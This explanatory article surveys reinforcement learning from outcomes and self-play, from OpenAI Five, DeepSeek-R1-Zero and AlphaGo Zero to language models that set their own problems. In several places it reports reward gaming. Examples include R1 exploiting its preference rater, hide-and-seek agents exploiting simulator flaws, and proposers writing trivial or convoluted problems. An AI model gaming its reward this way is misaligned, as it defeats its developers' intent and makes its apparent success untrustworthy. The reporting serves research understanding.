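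Berner and colleagues also tried a small-scale training run with no reward except for winning or losing. On their rating scale, random play scores 0, a scripted program that can beat beginners scores about 105, and the version that beat OG scores 254. A lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. The program trained this way reached 155, but it needed many more games than a run with intermediate rewards. It coordinated fights well late in the game and played less effectively at the beginning. The stated goal was therefore enough to produce competent play, but OpenAI did not repeat the experiment at full scale, so it is unknown whether the goal would have been enough to beat OG.

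In a second full run, OpenAI trained a new network from scratch with the final version of the program. The new network used about a fifth of the first run's computation and won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. It needed less computation because the team had spent ten months finding out what worked. That experience is also a human input, even though it isn't in the training data.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

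DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to solve problems in mathematics, programming and logic. Its name resembles AlphaGo Zero's, and both systems learned from results. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on a fixed collection of problems with no opponent, so it used reinforcement learning without self-play.

DeepSeek's developers started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model pretrained on text. Companies usually train such a model next on worked examples of good answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) explains that the developers skipped this stage because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried. They told it only to write out its reasoning first and then its answer, and marked where each should go.

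For every question, the model wrote 16 attempts. A program checked each final answer against the known one, or ran the model's code on test cases. A correct result earned a reward, and so did keeping to the required layout. Nothing checked the reasoning itself. Training then compared each attempt's reward, rᵢ, with the others for the same question:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

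Attempts with a positive Aᵢ become more likely and those with a negative Aᵢ less likely. Suppose all 16 attempts have the right layout and 4 of them are correct. Each correct attempt has an Aᵢ of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its Aᵢ is 3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. As in games, the most useful problems are neither too easy nor too hard.

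Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, with about 5.3 million attempts in total at roughly 200,000 different questions. DeepSeek scored the attempts with fixed rules because a neural network trained to judge answers is prone to specification gaming, in which a system scores well on the stated reward in a way the reward's author did not want.

The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a demanding American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Accuracy reached 86.7% when the model made several attempts and gave its most frequent answer. The model also did well in programming competitions and on graduate-level science questions.

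The model's answers grew during training from hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) to thousands. It increasingly checked its own steps and tried alternative approaches, and it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step. Nobody had rewarded length or self-checking, but people did influence the length. After 8,200 training steps, they doubled the maximum from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length then jumped.

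R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The reward did not depend on readability. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly reduced performance. R1's training also began with thousands of examples of readable reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero had been weak at writing and general questions. To address this, R1's later training used a much broader set of examples, around 800,000 according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Near the end, the developers also rewarded answers that were rated highly by a separate model, trained to predict human preferences. They used this reward for only 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because with more steps R1 could learn to exploit the model that rated its answers.

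R1-Zero learned without anyone showing it solutions to its training problems. But pretraining text normally includes many proofs, textbook explanations and computer programs written by people, so "without human examples" describes only the last stage of its training.

### What the programs discovered

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, so its play shows what it could discover from the rules alone. After three hours of training it played like a human beginner, concentrating on capturing stones. After 19 hours its play took account of territory and which groups were safe. Silver and colleagues also tracked its use of joseki, the standard corner sequences that Go players have refined over centuries, and found that it had discovered five well-known ones independently. At 10 hours it favoured a weak corner move, and at 47 hours its most frequent sequence was one that professionals also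 play often. Later it switched to a variation that human players had not known.

The rediscoveries are good evidence that those sequences are strong and not just traditional. Human beginners learn about ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero learned about them only much later in training, which surprised its developers. In a ladder, one player repeatedly threatens to capture a group, which flees in a zigzag that can cross the whole board. One possible reason for the delay is that a ladder can run for dozens of moves and depend on a single stone in the far corner, so a short search from its start would not reach its end.

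AlphaZero arrived at many concepts that human chess players have. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could detect many of them in the activity of its network.

OpenAI's experiment with hide-and-seek let programs discover tools. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put one to three hiders and as many seekers in a simulated world with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The hiders received 1 at each moment when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Nobody got a reward for touching a box or a ramp, but each side's success gave the other a reason to find something new:

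| Games played (approximate) | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them before building |
| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
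| Later | Hiders lock every box before building |

Baker and colleagues had expected the contest to end when the hiders locked the ramps. Players could ride boxes only because a quirk in the simulation let them push themselves along without touching the ground, and a box they held beneath them moved too. While learning to win, the programs found other flaws as well. Some hiders shielded themselves with boxes and ran out of the play area, despite a penalty of −10 for leaving.

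The researchers supplied boxes, ramps and the ability to lock things, but they did not suggest any of these strategies. When they varied the rooms less from game to game, fewer of the strategies appeared. They also tested whether the skills carried over to five other tasks in the same world, such as remembering a starting point or placing boxes on marked spots. Programs trained on hide-and-seek learned faster and did better on three of the five, but only slightly, so much of what they had learned seems to have been specific to the game.

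### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Programs can also discover things that experts don't know. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for chess ideas in AlphaZero that were missing from human games, and tested whether top players could learn them.

AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. At each step along a line, the network's internal activity is a list of numbers, z. The researchers looked for another list, v, that consistently separates the preferred line from a rejected one:

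v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

The dot means multiplying corresponding numbers and adding the products. Among the lists that satisfy this condition at every step, the method picks one that is mostly zeros, which keeps the concept simple. Each v is a candidate concept, and positions where it separates the lines in the same way serve as examples of it.

Most candidate concepts were not useful for teaching. For each concept, Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the examples. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then compared how well patterns from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games could reproduce each concept's vector v. They kept only the concepts that AlphaZero's games reproduced better, which removed 27.1% of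 the remainder.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, took part in the study. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them in words.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
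| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero uses a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens the defence of Black's king, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster wanted to put it at once. The weakness later lets White give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, without any immediate gain, and still stand better. Each element was familiar, but a grandmaster called one plan from the same concept "not natural".

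Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues give the average gain as 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because whole-number changes with this pattern imply a standard error of at least 0.3. Even with the larger error, the gain would probably be more than luck. No comparison group practised on other difficult puzzles, so the players may only have learned to look for stranger moves, a possibility the researchers acknowledge. But the scores may also understate what the players learned, because a solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, notes that in the final phase, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose a different one.

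### How human Go changed

The evidence from Go is on a much larger scale. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used KataGo to rate 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They looked at the first 60 moves of each game. The quality of play changed little for 66 years and rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of strong programs in 2017. Players also departed from known sequences earlier in the game.

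Before 2016, moves that took a game away from known play tended to be mistakes. On the study's quality index, they were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, compared with only about 0.09 points worse afterwards.

Shin and colleagues found that players improved even where memorising the programs' moves should help least, though memorisation could explain some of the overall improvement. Moves that differed from KataGo's choice, about 60% of the total, got better. So did moves 21 to 50, by which point almost every game is in a position nobody has seen before. Players also replied better when an opponent had just left the program's recommended line.

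However, KataGo's ratings are biased toward players who study with programs like it, because these players tend to play moves that KataGo rates highly, whether or not those moves suit a human who has to play the rest of the game. A natural experiment gives better evidence about what caused the change. *Computers and chess masters*, a review, describes a study in which Korean players who were in the army and had no access to the new programs did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

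Other studies find less of a break with the past. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) examined more than 118,000 human games played since 1600 and found that AI had only a modest and short-lived effect on the distribution of opening moves. This is compatible with the results of Shin and colleagues, because Beheim's measures use the first two moves, whereas Shin and colleagues followed games much further. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, human moves had been growing more similar to those of a program like AlphaGo Zero over 300 years, although the similarity increased steeply from 2017.

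The timing also varies with what researchers measure. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly different parts of the board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This interdependence was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise in 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before. Players now keep more of the board unresolved at once, as strong programs do. But the rise began eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, when the best Go programs were far weaker than professionals, so self-play programs can't be the whole cause.

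Some of the influence came from programs that had learned from human games. The version of AlphaGo that played Lee had started by imitating people, but it estimated only a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play its most famous move, the 37th of the second game. A program that starts from human examples can therefore still play original moves if it goes on to learn from results.

### New abilities or existing ones

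AlphaGo Zero started with random weights, so all of its skill came from training. R1-Zero's skill is harder to attribute to reinforcement learning because it started from a pretrained model that could already solve some of the problems. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives such a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably.

DeepSeek's developers take the first view, arguing that unrestricted reinforcement learning encourages new ways of reasoning and that copying human solutions would have capped the model's performance. In support of this, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose fivefold, and it did better on problems with checkable answers than comparable models trained on human demonstrations.

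Their results also fit the second view. Training strengthens only what the model has already written in one of its attempts. The word "wait" became much more frequent, as one would expect if training were selecting a habit the model already had. One cannot tell from accuracy on a single attempt whether a model lacks an ability or rarely uses it. If a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, it has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64. Training that raises the 5% to 80% makes the model far more useful without extending the range of problems it can solve.

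A fairer test is to give the pretrained model many attempts at each problem and see whether the trained model solves any that the pretrained model never solves. This test can still mislead because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guesses often enough will sometimes be right. Training has the same weakness because R1-Zero's reward depended on the answer and not on the reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) argues that rewarding correct answers does not ensure that anyone can check the reasoning, or that the answer depends on it. If so, longer and more careful-looking reasoning is weak evidence of a new ability unless changing the reasoning also changes the answer.

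The disagreement is partly about what counts as having an ability. A program that plays Go at random has some tiny chance of playing a perfect game, but nobody would say that AlphaGo Zero merely brought out an existing skill. Reinforcement learning can also work in stages. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, only 1.6% of batches of 16 attempts will contain a success. Practice on easier problems might raise the success rate to 5%, and then more than half of the batches will contain a success to learn from. An ability built up this way was hardly present at the start, even though no single step went beyond what the model could already do. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) considers reinforcement learning together with the stages before it, including mid-training, which comes between pretraining and reinforcement learning.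 How much reinforcement learning can add probably depends on what the model can do, at least occasionally, after those stages.

R1-Zero could not have started from random weights, as AlphaGo Zero did. When two random players play Go, one of them wins, so AlphaGo Zero could learn from its first game. A language model with random weights would answer every question with gibberish, all 16 attempts would earn no reward, and the model would learn nothing. R1-Zero has no opponent to keep the difficulty at its level, so it depends on pretraining to make some of its first attempts succeed, and on people to supply problems it can sometimes solve.

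## Language models that set their own problems

People supplied the problems for R1-Zero. To rely less on people, researchers have tried having a language model write the problems as well as solve them.

In these systems, a proposer sets a problem, a solver attempts it, and a verifier checks the attempt. Some papers call the proposer a challenger, conjecturer or questioner. One model can fill all three roles, or separate copies can. The solver earns a reward for correct answers, and the proposer earns one for problems that the solver gets right only some of the time, which keeps the difficulty near the solver's level. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traces this arrangement to experiments from 2017 and 2018 in which a proposer set goals for a solver in navigation and control tasks.

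Methods of checking answers vary a great deal in reliability.

### AlphaProof

The most reliable verifiers check formal proofs. Lean is a programming language for mathematics, and its software accepts a proof only if every step is valid. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how DeepMind's AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's method to Lean. A state consists of the facts established so far and the goals still to prove. An action is a tactic, a short command that carries out one logical step. Each tactic earns a reward of −1, which favours short proofs. If a tactic splits the goal into two parts that need 3 and 5 more steps, the return from there is −5, because AlphaProof counts only the longest branch. A network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates the return, and a tree search tests the tactics in Lean.

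Every game of Go starts from the empty board, and self-play reaches other positions from there. Mathematics has no such starting point, so AlphaProof needs a large supply of statements to prove. DeepMind used a language model to translate about 1 million problems written in ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. A translation that changes a problem's meaning is still useful, because AlphaProof can learn by proving or disproving the new statement.

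AlphaProof started from many human examples. Its network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then to imitate about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. Reinforcement learning then took about 80,000 TPU-days, or about 219 TPU-years. That is somewhat more than AlphaZero's training in Go took, and the chips were newer.

AlphaProof comes closest to setting its own problems when it is stuck on a hard one. A language model writes variants of that problem, such as simplifications and generalisations, and AlphaProof trains on them while continuing to work on the original. Hubert and colleagues tested this on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates. Increasing the search from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours per problem raised the share solved by more than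 10 percentage points. Training on variants added another 15 percentage points, but used up to hundreds of TPU-days per problem.

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest one in the competition, after several days of computation. Together with a separate geometry program, it earned a silver-medal score. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that a Lean system called Aristotle performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad problems, and that two others solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam.

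### Absolute Zero: running code to check answers

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, did away with collected problems. They use one language model as both proposer and solver, and it practises on short Python programs. Take a program that doubles a number and adds 1, so that an input of 3 gives an output of 7. The model can practise three kinds of reasoning on it:

- In deduction, it receives the program and the input and predicts the output.
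- In abduction, it receives the program and the output and looks for an input that produces it.
- In induction, it receives inputs and outputs and writes the program.

For a deduction problem, the proposer writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the correct output. Python also checks the solver's answer. To encourage variety, the proposer's instructions include a few of its earlier problems and a request for something different.

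The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. If it solves a problem in a fraction s of its attempts, the proposer earns 1 − s, or nothing if s is 0. A problem the solver gets right a quarter of the time therefore earns the proposer 0.75.

Zhao and colleagues report that their system scored an average of 1.8 points higher on mathematics and programming tests than earlier models trained by reinforcement learning on tens of thousands of human-selected problems. Practice on programs also raised the mathematics scores of two models with 7 billion parameters by 10.9 and 15.2 points. Larger models improved more overall, with gains of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

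As with R1-Zero, the "zero data" in the paper's title refers only to the last stage of training, and what a model had learned earlier affected its results. A model specialised in code began that stage 3.6 points behind its general-purpose counterpart in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead.

### R-Zero: agreement among the solver's answers

Running code does not settle every question that a model might ask in ordinary language. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, therefore use agreement as the check. The solver answers each question several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, set out the proposer's reward, which is based on

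1 − 2 |p − ½|

where p is the share of answers that match the most common one. The reward is highest when half of them match. R-Zero subtracts a penalty for questions that closely resemble others in the same batch, because the proposer could otherwise repeat one good question endlessly.

Suppose the solver answers a question ten times and gives 12 five times, 15 three times, and two other answers once each. The proposer receives the full reward of 1, and the solver learns to answer 12 more often. If the correct answer is 15, this training reinforces a mistake. The method works only if the solver's most common answer is usually right.

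Language models usually seem to improve early in training on problems they set themselves. Huang and colleagues report that R-Zero raised the scores of a 4-billion-parameter model by 6.49 points in mathematics and 7.54 in general reasoning. They also report that an 8-billion-parameter model gained 3.81 points in general reasoning after three rounds. Wang and colleagues ran R-Zero and Absolute Zero on the 4-billion-parameter model. R-Zero raised its average on seven mathematics tests by 6.4 points, and Absolute Zero raised it by 3.9, even though Absolute Zero has the more reliable verifier. One possible reason is that R-Zero practises mathematics directly, while Absolute Zero practises on programs.

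### SPIRAL: playing real games

*SPIRAL* (2025) has language models play two-player zero-sum games against themselves over many turns, so it doesn't need a proposer, which might write pointless problems. As in Go, the opponent sets the difficulty and the rules determine the winner, so a common mistake can't be treated as the correct answer.

Few people want a language model for its skill at such games, so what it learns has to carry over to other tasks. *SPIRAL* argues that the games encourage reasoning more generally. Learning hide-and-seek helped OpenAI's programs only a little on other tasks in the same simulated world, but a pretrained language model starts with far more general knowledge. Researchers can direct a proposer, by contrast, toward the problems they want solved.

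### Self-Guided Self-Play

Bailey and colleagues took this approach. They started from a fixed set of hard Lean problems and asked how many of them self-play could eventually solve. In their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, the proposer sees one unsolved problem at a time and writes a simpler statement that might help with it. The solver makes eight attempts at both the original and the new statement, and Lean checks the proofs. A third copy of the model, the Guide, scores how relevant and how clearly formulated the new statement is. The proposer's reward is

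reward = (1 − s) × q

Here s is the share of the attempts that succeed, and q is the Guide's quality score on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward is 0 if no attempt succeeds or if the statement is among the easiest 30% in its batch. For example:

| Statement | Attempts solved | 1 − s, after the exclusions | Quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant and clear | 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| Relevant and clear, but harder | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
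| Relevant and clear, but beyond the solver | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Relevant and clear, but among the easiest 30% | 7 of 8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Needlessly complex | 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

Before each update, the program rescales these rewards so that the lowest in the batch is 0 and the highest is 1.

In the experiments, the Guide awards a problem up to 5 points for relevance, 2 for a simple conclusion and 1 for having no unnecessary assumptions. A problem with a very complex conclusion scores 0, however relevant it is. No person writes the practice problems, but Bailey and colleagues wrote these criteria after a long trial run in which they read the generated problems and told the Guide to penalize the flaws they found.

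The test set contained 3,323 problems, ranging from school to undergraduate mathematics, which other researchers had translated automatically into Lean. Bailey and colleagues had removed problems that earlier provers solved easily and those that appeared to be false. The solver was a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, already trained extensively in Lean with reinforcement learning. After 200 rounds of self-play, it had solved more of the problems than the 671-billion-parameter version did with four attempts at each.

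This comparison favours the small model, which made about 1,600 attempts at each problem over 200 rounds and trained on its successes. A problem counted as solved if any attempt worked. The result therefore shows that self-play can make progress on a chosen set of hard problems, but not that the small model had become better at proving new theorems.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems, without a proposer, is a better baseline. It left 1,346 problems unsolved after 4 million attempts. Self-Guided Self-Play solved almost 10% of these, but it used twice as many attempts. Bailey and colleagues also fitted curves to estimate what share of the problems each method would eventually solve. Self-Guided Self-Play had an estimated limit of 67.1%, 7% higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning, and passed the baseline's estimated limit in fewer than 80 rounds.

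They then removed parts of the method to see what had helped. Without the Guide, the proposer produced more problems suitable for training, but the solver made less progress on the original ones. More than 80% of the new statements eventually had conclusions that joined alternatives with "or", compared with under 10% in the original set, and conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. Such a statement is true if any one of its alternatives is true, so it can be hard enough to earn a reward just because the solver must find the right alternative among many. Finding it teaches the solver little about the original problem.

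The estimated limit without the Guide was 65.5%, 1.6 percentage points lower than with it. Refitting the curve to random halves of the data moved the estimate by about 1.1 points, so this gap alone would be weak evidence. But the full method was also ahead at every point during training.

Removing both the Guide and the unsolved problems in the proposer's instructions hurt performance much more. The proposer still wrote plenty of difficult statements, but the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning. To be useful practice, the statements therefore had to be both difficult and relevant to something the solver had yet to learn.

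Another version left the proposer untrained, as AlphaProof does with the model that writes its variants. This version beat ordinary reinforcement learning, but the solver soon learned to solve the problems the proposer could write, so fewer useful ones remained.

### Why these loops stall

Most systems of this kind improve quickly and then stop improving or get worse. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collects several reports of this. Absolute Zero's proposer tends to write programs that return their input unchanged, and R-Zero's performance peaks early and then declines.

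Trivial problems may arise partly because Absolute Zero deducts a point when the proposer's output is invalid, for instance when the program doesn't run. A problem that the solver always gets right earns the proposer nothing, but this is still better than losing a point for an ambitious program that fails. Bailey and colleagues found the opposite failure, needless complexity, when the reward depended only on difficulty. In both cases the proposer does well on its reward without writing problems that help the solver.

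The solver's answers can also lose variety. Bailey and colleagues tried CISPO, a common type of training rule that compares attempts at the same problem. The solver soon gave nearly the same answer on every attempt, so it solved most problems either always or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning. They had success with a rule that trained the solver only on problems it had solved in at most half of its attempts.

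Wang and colleagues measured the loss of variety directly. They ran R-Zero for 15 rounds and had the solver make eight attempts at each of 500 problems it had not trained on.

| Round | Correct on a single attempt | Correct at least once in eight | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

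The model's single-attempt accuracy and variety both fell after round 4, so it was losing the ability to solve some problems. If training had only made the model more consistent, its accuracy should have held steady or risen as variety fell.

A drifting verifier could produce this pattern. In R-Zero, a mistake that becomes the most common answer earns a reward, which makes it more common still in the next round, and nothing outside the model can correct the mistake. Liu and colleagues note that some systems periodically recalibrate the verifier with known answers, and that performance can otherwise fall rapidly. Lean and Python do not drift in this way, but they can't prevent a proposer from setting useless problems.

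Wang and colleagues propose a warning signal for repetition. After each round they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers, and then measure how well it predicts the next round's:

C = (average prediction error on the new round) − (average prediction error on the previous round)

If C is close to 0, the new material adds little to the previous round's. In the 15-round run, C reached 0 in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Across six runs with different training methods, stopping once C had stayed low for two rounds raised average accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, within one percentage point of the result of stopping at the best possible time.

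C measures novelty, though, and new material isn't always worth learning. A proposer that wrote random symbols would also be hard to predict. The signal might have missed the failure in Bailey and colleagues' experiment, because the statements kept changing as they became more convoluted.

### Whether a closed loop can add information

A more basic objection to these systems is that a model seems to have nothing to learn from itself. If one model writes the problems, the answers and the judgements, all three come from the same weights. Information theory implies that processing data cannot add information about the outside world that the data did not already contain.

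AlphaZero shows that this conclusion is too strong. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine which moves are best, but working out those moves takes an enormous amount of computation. As *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* points out, a short program can generate all of AlphaZero's training data, but the trained network is vastly larger than that program because it stores the results of the computation.

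Liu and colleagues try to make this precise with the idea of learnable information. Imagine describing some data as briefly as possible, first by giving a model of its patterns and then by listing whatever the model fails to predict:

total length = length of the model + length of the data given the model

Among the models that a learner of limited size and computing time could use, one gives the shortest total description of the data. The length of that model is the amount of learnable information in the data, and the rest of the description looks like noise to this learner. A million repetitions of one digit contain almost none of either, while a million coin flips are almost all noise. A large collection of games by strong chess players contains a good deal of learnable information, because a long model of how they play would greatly shorten the description of their moves. The amount depends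 on the learner, since a larger model may capture a pattern that is too complex for a smaller one.

One model can set itself useful problems by choosing ones that are easier to create than to solve. For example, multiplying two prime numbers is easier than recovering them from their product. Acting as proposer, the model can choose the primes, give the solver only their product, and check the answer by multiplying. The product already determines the primes, so the answer adds no information in the strict sense, but a solver that learns to find them gains a new ability. If the numbers are too large for any method available to the solver, the answers look random to it and it learns nothing.

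The objection therefore holds for facts that don't follow from anything the system has, but not for consequences it can work out and check. Self-play on chess or Lean proofs can't reveal the height of a particular mountain, for example. The objection is also stronger against R-Zero than against AlphaProof, because Lean applies the rules of logic to each new proof, whereas R-Zero's majority answers only combine what the solver already tends to say. Combining answers can still help if the solver gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, which is consistent with R-Zero's early gains.

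Liu and colleagues tested their account in small experiments with Absolute Zero's three kinds of problem. They estimated learnable information from how much a model's predictions improved as it trained on the generated data. Stronger proposers produced more learnable information, and induction problems contained more than the other two kinds. During repeated self-play, the amount fluctuated sharply and did not grow, which is consistent with their explanation of why loops stall. They acknowledge that the measure is new and not widely validated, and that not everything a model can learn from data is useful for a task.

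They conclude that a lasting loop must improve the proposer and verifier along with the solver, give the model more capacity over time, and seek information from outside. Their experiments do not test a system that does all three. Bailey and colleagues kept the solver the same size and the Guide unchanged for 200 rounds, and the solver was still making progress on problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. Growing capacity is therefore not necessary for a run of that length. Their proposer did have a target outside the loop, the fixed set of unsolved problems.

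### Starting from random networks

Pretraining makes it hard to tell how much self-play adds to these language models. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, from September 2026, avoids this problem. Its generator writes programs, and its learner predicts their output. Both start with random weights, and neither trains on natural data.

The generator writes in a minimal programming language in which any string of symbols runs without error. The language has eight basic instructions, which can in principle express any computation. The researchers added ten shortcuts for patterns common in programs people write in such languages.

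They first considered rewarding the generator for output that was hard to predict. But random bytes are as hard to predict as anything can be, and there is nothing in them to learn. The reward they chose instead compares two directions:

reward = |g · d|

Here g describes how the learner's weights would change if it trained on the new program's output, and d describes how they have actually changed over the second half of training so far. After 1,000 rounds, for instance, d covers the last 500. (The full formula also rescales each weight's contribution.)

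Suppose the learner had only two weights and d were (2, 1). A program with g = (1, 1) would earn 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3, because it continues in the direction the learner has been improving. Random output might give g = (−1, 2), which earns |−2 + 2| = 0. A program that the learner already predicts perfectly gives g = (0, 0) and also earns 0. Over many rounds, the effects of random output should largely cancel out, while those of a reusable pattern build up.

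The researchers then tested the learner on natural data it had never seen, such as web text, images, music and DNA. They measured the average number of bits it needed to encode each byte. Giving all 256 possible bytes equal probability takes 8 bits per byte. For a model with 1 million parameters, the table compares self-play with training on the output of randomly written programs.

| Data | Trained on random programs | Trained by self-play |
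|---|---|---|
| Web text | 7.75 | 5.34 |
| Program code in C | 7.92 | 4.16 |
| Formal mathematics | 7.39 | 3.38 |
| Audio (8-bit) | 3.93 | 2.27 |
| DNA | 3.02 | 2.29 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 |

Self-play helped on everything except random bytes, where no method can help. The DNA data use only eight symbols, so a model that had learned only this would need 3 bits per symbol. The learner did about that well after training on random programs, and somewhat better after self-play.

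Results also improved predictably with computation. For each kind of data, the researchers fitted the curve

L = E + A·C^(−α)

where L is the number of bits per byte, C is the amount of computation, and E is the level that L approaches but never goes below. For web text α was 0.123, so ten times the computation removes about 25% of the remaining gap between L and E. Published values for models trained directly on text range from 0.048 to 0.099. The self-play model therefore approaches its own limit at least as quickly, but that limit is worse because the model never learns facts specific to natural text, such as which words exist.

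The self-play model is far from a useful language model. Large models trained on text typically need around 1 bit per byte or less, and the biggest model in the self-play experiments had under 25 million parameters. It learned more general skills. Given enough examples in its input, it could reverse a string or look up a value in a list with almost perfect accuracy. By round 512, the generator had found programs for sequences like the Fibonacci numbers, while a search of 164 million random programs found none.

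The claim of zero data is true of the weights, which natural data never changed, but the researchers chose the learning rates, batch size and one other setting by checking which gave the best predictions on web text and DNA. The results for text and DNA are therefore less independent than those for images or music. Training on artificial grammars designed by people taught the learner more about text and code than self-play did, although self-play was better for images, music and speech.

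Self-play may be more useful as preparation for ordinary training. A model that began with self-play needed 320 million tokens of audio data to finish training, compared with 496 million for one that began with random weights. For images, it needed 421 million instead of 588 million. These figures don't include the self-play itself. The difference in quality had also narrowed considerably by the end of training.

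### Search, long documents and writing

A model can look up facts that self-play cannot supply. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies the proposer and solver to search agents, models that answer questions by searching for information in several steps. The proposer writes hard questions with checkable answers and adjusts the questions based on the solver's results. *Dr. Zero* reports that its agents match or exceed strong agents trained on curated questions and answers. *LongZero* (2026) extends the approach to reasoning over long documents.

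Open-ended writing is harder because no program can check whether an essay is good. *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to such tasks, and *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the proposer and solver. The judge in *J-Zero* relies on pairs of answers with the preferred one set in advance, so part of the standard still comes from outside the training loop. Bailey and colleagues suggest that perfect checking may not be necessary, since people often learn from problems they set themselves and can check only imperfectly. R-Zero's first few rounds support this, but its later decline suggests that an imperfect judge needs some outside correction to sustain long training.

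## The proposal to state only the outcome

R-Zero had no source of correction outside the model, which may be why its answers eventually got worse. David Silver, who led the research behind AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's standard textbook, want the correction to come from the world. Their paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) describes systems that would learn mainly by acting and observing the effects. A person would name an outcome, such as better sleep or a stronger material, and the system would find its own way to achieve it. Silver and Sutton expect such systems to surpass people in many fields.

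### From one reward to many abilities

The proposal builds on a hypothesis from *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote. The paper proposes that all the abilities that make up intelligence serve the single goal of obtaining as much reward as possible. One of its examples is a squirrel that tries to eat as much as possible. To keep eating through the winter, the squirrel has to recognise nuts, climb, and remember where it buried its food. None of these abilities needs its own reward, because each helps the squirrel eat. According to Wang's slides on the paper, the hypothesis also covers perception, language, social intelligence and imitation.

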